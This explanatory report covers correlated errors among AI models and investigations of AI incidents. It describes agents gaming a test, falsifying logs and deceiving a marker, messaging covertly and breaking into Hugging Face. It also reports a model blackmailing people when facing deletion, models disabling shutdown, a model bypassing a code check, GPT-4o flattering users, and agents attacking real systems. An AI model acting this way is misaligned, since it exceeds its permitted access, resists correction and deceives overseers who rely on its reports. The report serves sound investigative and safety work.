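Models now often mark other models' work, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will take that mistake for a right answer. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges all tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for how good the marked models really were. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

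It is unclear whether errors are still becoming more alike as models improve. The models in Kim's and Goel's comparisons date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated either comparison directly on the models of late 2026. Faulty answer keys may also explain at least some of the trend. As models improve, questions with faulty keys may make up a growing share of their remaining errors, and good models will all be marked wrong on those questions for giving the same correct answer.

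Newer models still share errors. *Humanity's First Exam* contains several variants of each puzzle, and in one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The 18 models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three variants produced only 11 failures in total. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) has a possible counterexample. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of two strong models from the Claude and Gemini families had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

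Correlations between pairs of models' errors can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models on 480 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46, and a standard statistical model based on that figure predicted that all 15 would be wrong on about 0.1% of the questions. In fact, all 15 were wrong on 16 questions (3.3%). The gap persisted when the comparison included only one model from each company's family.

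Different models' forecasting errors also appear to be highly correlated, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies on estimating the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the models amount to one forecaster with some noise.

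But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Everyone's forecast is then too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, which makes any two forecasters' errors correlate. Suppose half of all events happen, and two people who know nothing about them guess independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around 50%. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

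Buyers can reduce shared errors if they know which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models responded to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Texts that share patterns compress better together, even if their meanings differ. Pairs that were less alike on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, though the link was modest (average correlation −0.22). When groups of five models chosen for diversity voted, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of comparably accurate models.

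### Mistakes that people and models have in common

Models may agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from biology to reading comprehension. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. Small models did this almost as often as large ones. Two students who both got a question wrong would therefore also agree more than a third of the time, so Kim and colleagues' baseline of 33% makes the models' agreement look somewhat more unusual than it is.

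People and models also make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about simple causes and effects. Both groups knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when somebody turns the stove on, but they often answered incorrectly when the soup was on the table, where it would keep cooling. People were right 71% of the time overall. The kinds of question they found hard were also hard for the model that matched them best, with a correlation of 0.89.

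However, that model was the closest match among dozens, and it was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, and their results were less like people's. The resemblance may therefore fade as models improve, at least in which questions are difficult.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the wrong rule behind each mistake that people and AI models made on a set of puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a hidden change and has to make the same change to a new grid. An AI model proposed small edits to a computer program that solves the puzzle correctly, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that a particular person or model had given. This method reproduced about half of the human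 errors and 52% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on which model was tested and how long it reasoned.

The reconstructed rules were similar for people and models. Both tended to choose a rule that was simpler than the right one, and often one that fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was relying on the wrong feature, which accounted for 45% of the reconstructed human errors and between 43% and 64% of the models'. In one puzzle, the rarest shape should turn red, but many people coloured the shape furthest to the right, which happened to work in the first two examples.

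LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from AI errors by the edits. Given one of each, a classifier would correctly tell which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% to 77% for models less accurate than people, but 57% to 63% for models more accurate than people, which was not reliably better than guessing.

This is good but limited evidence that human and AI mistakes can look alike. The comparison left out about half the mistakes because no small edit reproduced them. The classifiers used only rough counts of the operations in each program, and errors from just 56 puzzles. A subtler classifier might be better at telling human and AI mistakes apart.

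Yet in the same study, people and models mostly failed on different puzzles. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models, though three of the four model entries were the same model at different levels of effort. A person who makes the same kinds of mistakes as a model can still be a useful check on it if they make them on different problems. The similarity in kinds of mistakes is more useful to an investigator, who can start from familiar explanations such as an oversimplified rule.

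### Are the errors systematic or erratic?

A second attempt by the same model helps only if its mistakes vary. Hägele and colleagues separated consistent errors from those that change between runs, and compared small and large versions of one model, Qwen3. On easy questions, the larger versions' remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of errors that varied between runs stayed about the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. So a more capable model makes fewer errors, but they are not necessarily more predictable. Combining several attempts reduced the share that varied, as expected.

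Kelly and colleagues found that failures in newer models were a fairly even mixture of consistent and occasional ones. They required a model to solve four variants of a puzzle four times each, and even the best model did so for only 92.4% of the puzzles. On average, about half of the shortfall came from variants that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from variants that it sometimes solved. A model that failed on one variant could often solve a slightly different one. Among the 12 best models, most puzzles with any failure had failures on just one of the four variants. A tester who tries only one wording can therefore easily miss a fault that occurs every time with another.

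People are also partly consistent in their mistakes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a second group of 70 people later revisited some of the questions they had got wrong. They tended to repeat their errors and would even justify them.

### What test questions leave out

To compare mistakes, researchers need questions that people or models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept puzzles that a model had answered incorrectly, and Shi and colleagues looked for data sets on which a model scored below 70%. Error rates on such questions therefore don't measure how often a system fails in practice, where most cases may be routine.

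The correlations may not transfer either, because they depend on the mix of cases. Two checkers might each be wrong on 2% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, with errors that are otherwise unrelated. If half the cases are hard, as they might be in a general clinic, their errors will have a φ of 0.22 because both checkers do worse on the hard half. If all the cases are hard, as they might be in a specialist clinic, φ will be 0. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a particular pair of checkers in the situations they will meet, which a buyer cannot infer just because different companies made them.

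The people in these studies were mostly online raters and students. A radiologist, by contrast, has years of training, the patient's history and a colleague to consult, but also night shifts and a queue of scans. The models were also tested under artificial conditions. *Humanity's First Exam* gave them one turn and no tools, whereas an AI agent at work may search the web, run programs and act on what it finds for hours, with chances to notice a mistake or build on it.

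Tests usually count all wrong answers equally. In Kelly and colleagues' puzzles, 40% of the models' wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. Being off by one is harmless when counting mugs, but when counting surgical instruments it could leave one inside a patient. The harm depends on who acts on the answer and what other safeguards could stop them.

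## Investigations of single AI incidents

Harm caused by an AI agent at work usually results from a chain of events, including decisions by people. An investigator who reconstructs the chain can see where someone might have interrupted it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment or making up results. The total shows that such behaviour is not a one-off, but it leaves out the chain of events behind each incident and cannot explain why it happened. A case report can at least narrow down the explanations, because each possible cause implies something about the order of events or about what the same system would do in a slightly different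 situation.

### A flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the rollout finished.

In a post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and the company thought the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery. But the update also included several other changes that had each looked helpful on their own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

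The post-mortem was clearer about how the update came to be released. Automated tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A count of incidents would not show that testers had noticed something wrong and that the company had given more weight to its measurements.

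### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took longer to understand, partly because two companies were investigating it without knowing it was the same event. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an intruder in its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The next day, they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI discovered its agents' role when it did only because some of them had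 gone on to attack OpenAI itself. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

OpenAI acknowledged in a technical report on 26 August that there had been earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The responders shut it down, fixed the flaws they knew of and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July.

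By the next day, agents had found another way to use the service as a message board, and they were soon on the internet again. The repair had blocked one method but had not changed how the agents responded to obstacles. OpenAI admits that the managers responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The staff on call in June had already identified both the test and the message board, although these warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time.

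### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. The investigators spent six days at the company over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

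OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack. They used login details that people had left exposed on the internet, gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data and code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards off.

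Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated marker worked. Early accounts, including The Decoder's in July, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. By Wijk and colleagues' account, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of finding one another. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the marker to go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They then spent most of their effort on ways to deceive the marker.

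OpenAI's version of the test had no such marker. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have passed by simply handing in their answers.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. A company that thinks its agents were looking for answers may respond by hiding the answers better, which would have helped little in this case. Yet OpenAI's report, published the same day, described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

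Many of the agents had a reason to cheat, because their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI instead counted the tasks that no model had ever solved, and found 198 out of 898. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. Agents with impossible tasks probably use more of their budget, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. Rerunning the test without the unsolved tasks would help to separate them.

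The agents also influenced one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but teach the other agents something useful.

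One agent's discovery changed the behaviour of hundreds, which is worse than a shared fault. The 700 attackers are therefore much weaker evidence of the model's general tendencies than 700 separate failures would be. The 90% figure also doesn't apply to agents in general, because most of the agents on the board got there by looking for ways to cheat.

### False entries in the logs

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified log entries to show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious trials, but they accept that they could have overlooked subtler cases. They expect the real share to be somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some falsified entries that they knew about. In the reasoning they read, agents always planned to mislead the automated marker and never mentioned misleading people.

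This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, though OpenAI may have been describing other runs or other copies of the logs. An investigator who received the transcripts would still have read about some events that never happened.

An activity log is better than a witness's memory only if the system it describes cannot alter it. A second record helps investigators check the log. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the matching actions in the transcripts, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They saw no successful attempt to edit the board, but could not rule one out because agents had gained control of the underlying system the day before OpenAI made the copy.

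Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators relied on AI agents to search them, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

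This resembles the leniency that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges towards models like themselves. A model from a different company might have been a more independent reader.

### Who set the terms

Each report includes information that the other omits. Only OpenAI's explains how the company missed the early warnings, what it found in the model's training and what the agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the company gave the agents. The report also omits code and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's own post-mortem was a few pages shorter but had included code and evidence from its systems.

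In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues write that the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used anything else. So the agents had not misunderstood the task, and in Reason's terms their conduct looks more like a violation than a mistake.

But the outsiders did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, response or plans, so they could not confirm one of OpenAI's more reassuring claims. OpenAI says that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software used in its public products.

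Critics object that OpenAI, whose conduct was in question, had too much control over the investigation. It chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. It agreed to seven questions, including one it had requested about whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. On 28 July, the day before the two sides reached agreement, METR published a list of what such an investigation would need. The Decoder summarises the list, and the table compares it with the access that Wijk and colleagues describe.

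| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
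| For deeper studies, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

METR had also wanted investigators to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the planned fixes would address the causes, but the agreement excluded both questions. After the incident, OpenAI had blocked access to the main model, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most direct test of what the model would do.

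The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They add that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report marks as missing.

To its credit, OpenAI twice asked the investigators back after they complained in their drafts of gaps in the data. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added nearly 1,200 from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The account of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July is therefore fairly strong. But the public has little more than OpenAI's word on why it failed to notice and whether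 its repairs will work.

### Finding out why a model acted

The same action by an AI system can have very different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* is a 2026 post about model forensics, its writers' term for the study of why a model did something alarming. The post calls an action misalignment if the system knew it went against the user's intentions and did it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. If a confused model deletes important files, requiring a person's approval for deletions may be enough, but a model that is trying to escape oversight will look for a way around that rule.

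The post lists ten alarming acts for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one, researchers planted false, damaging claims about Anthropic in a Claude model's search results, and the model made up results of its own. The model had been trained to ignore attempts to hijack it and took the claims for one, though its response looked like deception. In another, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow a shutdown took priority.

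Some of these explanations are only partial. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test in which it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, the figure fell to 18%. The instruction accounts for most of the blackmail, but the blackmail that occurred without it still needs explaining.

The writers also chose their ten cases to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless. They use "benign" broadly. One of the ten cases concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which used methods its users would not have approved of because it was overzealous about finishing tasks. A few months later, Anthropic cited reckless actions by the same model as an earlier, milder form of the misalignment behind its own break-ins.

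The method is to form hypotheses about the cause and then test them. *Model Incrimination* describes six artificial environments in which researchers can practise. In the post's worked example, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a piece of software and save the change. The check found many old errors and blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors.

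The model wrote in its reasoning that fixing everything would be a lot of work. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was being lazy. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never advised leaving the errors alone, although it should sometimes have done so if it had sincerely thought that was right. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It chose the narrower review no more often after cheating than after honest work, although a model that knew it had done wrong might be expected to. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong, since the model may have suspected a test or failed to see how the choice of review could help it.

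### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic has applied similar methods to incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. On 30 July, the company said these were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated, and Anthropic assumed that Claude believed this. By September, Anthropic had decided that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote.

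Most of the evidence came from a run in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 outside computers installed it. Researchers showed the results the model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only three times, after about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the task.

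The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to the plan, this time with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. If the belief in a simulation had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

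Telling the model outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carried on partly because it had already started.

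In another of the break-ins, an unreleased Claude model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When the researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack. A report based only on the original run would therefore have given the misleading impression that the model corrects itself.

These experiments have weaknesses too. The reruns began partway through an attack, so the model may have been continuing an existing pattern. AI graders sorted most of the results, and staff could not check them all. Questioning the model was especially unreliable, since the share of its answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when researchers described the question as a private note.

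Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the reruns, because researchers have less experience interpreting reruns. This is surprising, given that Anthropic got its first diagnosis wrong by taking written reasoning at face value. One of its new automated monitors made the same error when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript. It concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

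### Tracing behaviour to training

Even a good explanation of one run does not show how the model came to behave that way. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning that its models had written during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

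In the same search, OpenAI found that agents had sometimes left notes for one another in shared systems. The overall rate of this unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks the models extended this behaviour to channels they had improvised.

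This history is plausible and fits the order of events, since agents were already leaving notes in May. But a behaviour that grows during training could have come from any of many things the model was learning at the time. The retraining experiments on METR's list would be a better test. If researchers retrain a model without the suspect tasks and the behaviour disappears, they have good evidence of a root cause. Retraining the largest models would be very expensive.

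Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of this reasoning in training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more exercises in good conduct reduced the problem, so this may be a partial remedy. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

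METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's break-ins as well. The terms Anthropic announced in September are broader than OpenAI's were. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The agreement was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend. On 23 November, METR's *Updates* page still listed no report on the investigation.

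## Public databases of AI incidents and what they show

Few AI failures get an investigation like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most publicly known failures appear in a news story, a court filing or a security researcher's blog, and nobody with access to the system's logs adds to the account. Several groups collect these accounts in searchable databases, which cover thousands of events, from warehouse accidents to deepfake scams. Journalists use the databases to report trends.

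### How a story becomes a record

Anyone can send an article to the AI Incident Database. An editor saves its full text as a "report" and then decides which incident, if any, the report is evidence for. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires the article to describe a specific event that harmed someone or nearly did, and the harm must be one that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

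The editor then searches the existing records for the same people, places, systems and distinctive phrases. If the event is already recorded, the editor adds the new report to that record. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident record with its own number, a date, a cautiously worded title and a description of about 500 characters. Tags identify who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and what technology was involved.

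*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two news reports about the same incident, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in a New Jersey warehouse. One outlet wrote that 54 Amazon workers had needed treatment, and the other that 24 had gone to hospital. A later lawsuit or fine would also count as part of that incident, not as a new one.

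The database accepts near misses only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A robot moving dangerously qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Similarly, invented court cases in a lawyer's private draft become an incident only when the lawyer files the draft. These rules exclude many trivial errors, but also most of the evidence about which built-in safeguards work.

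A concern with no event behind it, such as a paper about a theoretical attack, goes into a separate category of "issues".

When the same system causes a similar harm again for similar reasons, editors can record the new event as a "variant" of the first. If they don't know which system was involved, or the failure came about differently, they can only mark the two events as related. They may give a repeat its own full record if merging it with the first would hide that the victims or places were different. For a coordinated campaign, such as a series of deepfake scams, they may keep one record for the whole campaign and separate records for notable events within it.

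Russo and colleagues found in 2025 that editors were still matching reports to incidents by hand. They built software that ranks existing incidents by how similar in meaning they are to a new report. It did 15 to 25 percentage points better with the full text than with only the title. The software only suggests matches, so an editor would still have to choose. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to use AI tools in their research as long as they open every source and check the details themselves.

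In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). By the end of July the incident numbers had reached 1,618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD uses software for nearly all the work of finding and classifying AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service called Event Registry first scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups each day concern AI. A small OpenAI model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

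The models then classify each article in the same way, and the event gets the classification that most of its articles received. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels from three articles by highly ranked news outlets. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. The OECD reports about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place on its page and 30 in another.

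The software gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that the software will probably record later articles as a separate event. A fatal crash may therefore appear twice if it returns to the news when the trial opens a year later.

By mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One of the OECD's newest entries was about a study in which simulated AI agents developed their own shorthand. Nobody was harmed, so editors of the AI Incident Database would probably have filed it as an issue rather than an incident.

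The automatic labels can be wrong in ways that a person would notice. The OECD entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Its machine-written summary describes real breaches at outside companies, but the monitor labels the entry a hazard rather than an incident, on the grounds that the source describes no actual harm. The article was mainly about future dangers and the need for regulation, which seems to have caused the error. A count of only the monitor's incidents would omit this entry.

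### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

People choose the cases for the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, which also includes public disputes and automated systems that may not count as AI. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 1,478 entries from the repository. Each has a written summary with links to the original sources, and the editors label what made the case news, which ethical issues it raised, what harm it did and how those responsible reacted.

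The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and reclassify each incident by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and the risk level it would have under the EU's AI Act. The version described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covered 1,600 incidents. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database comes from a single set of reports.

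### Sorting incidents by cause and by harm

The AI Incident Database has one classification for the causes of failures and another for who was harmed and how badly. Editors don't have to use either. Engineers need to know the causes to prevent failures, while regulators deciding where to act first may care more about the harm.

The taxonomy for causes is called Goals, Methods and Failures. For each incident, an annotator records what the system was for (recognising faces, say), what technology it used and why it failed. The reason might be too little training data, or "concept drift", meaning the world has changed since the developers collected the data. Because press reports are often short and vague, annotators can mark a cause as known or possible, state how confident they are and attach the passage that supports their view.

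The classification by harm comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Krawczyk and colleagues list the four elements it requires: someone or something that suffered harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Annotators then describe the harm and the sector where it occurred.

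The harm in an incident can be much easier to classify than its cause. In one well-known case, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The harm is clear, since a passenger lost money to an airline. The cause is harder to classify because the model may have had no access to the real policy, or it may have had the right document and failed to use it, and these faults need different repairs. The airline's engineers could probably find out which happened, but a volunteer classifying the incident from a news article cannot.

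CSET's careful process for classifying incidents takes time. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classify each incident independently, a colleague reviews their work, and someone checks a random selection before publication. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) compared the two classifications when 214 incidents had CSET labels. In 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors had filled in the basic fields for nearly every incident but had filled in the optional classifications inconsistently.

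### Why reasonable editors disagree

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how closely two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research agreed when they read reports on ten incidents and classified them separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce and near misses get partial credit, the reviewers scored 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 on the severity of the harm. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the low score on severity is not surprising. It is hard to compare the harm to a teenager who sees a fake nude picture of herself with the harm to a pensioner who loses his savings, and the reports often leave out what happened to the victims afterwards.

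In a larger sample from Popchanovska and colleagues, two people each labelled the responses to 300 incidents, choosing up to five labels from a list of 32. They chose exactly the same labels for 81 incidents, or 27%. The 27% understates their agreement, because the researchers had deliberately included many rare categories and the two sets of labels usually overlapped. Still, the total for any one category would depend somewhat on who did the labelling.

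Paeth and colleagues argue that some of the ambiguity comes from the incidents themselves. If a hiring program has marked down women's applications for years, there may be no obvious date for the incident and no list of the people it harmed. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the earliest documented harm, then the date of a lawsuit or investigation if that is unknown, and the date of the news article only as a last resort. The same program might therefore be counted under 2019 or 2024, depending on what an editor could find.

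Language models can apply one set of rules to every record, which would at least make the errors more uniform. In the MIT pilot, several models agreed with the experts' negotiated final answers on severity at least as well as the two experts had agreed with each other, which is a low standard. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human score on all five classifications. But the team revised and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. The team plans to set aside new incidents for a larger study.

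### The Agent Incident Registry

News stories rarely explain how an AI agent went wrong, for example whether an attacker had tricked it or a person had approved its actions. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a database to record such details. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

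Kumar and colleagues required every record to have a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They set aside another 52 leads without this support. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all 487 records with the labels in view, so the team could not measure how often two people would have agreed independently. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for AI agents.

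The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, which was real harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Kumar and colleagues counted this as a demonstration because no customer is known to have been harmed.

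Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but that percentage is not the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. Kumar and colleagues show why by dividing the records according to how each event came to light.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
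| Weakness reported by researchers or the vendor | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall share of records that involve harm, 38%, mostly reflects how many records came from actual use and how many came from researchers. People usually hear about a failure in actual use because it has hurt someone, whereas researchers try to find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, so hardly any records belong to a group with a share near 38%. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses and demonstrations, with the same small proportion causing harm, the overall share would have fallen to 24% without any agent becoming safer.

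A single prolific source can noticeably affect the share of records that involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues looked separately at the 336 records in which a generative AI system had itself taken the action, and found real harm in 81 of them (24%). One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without that website and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

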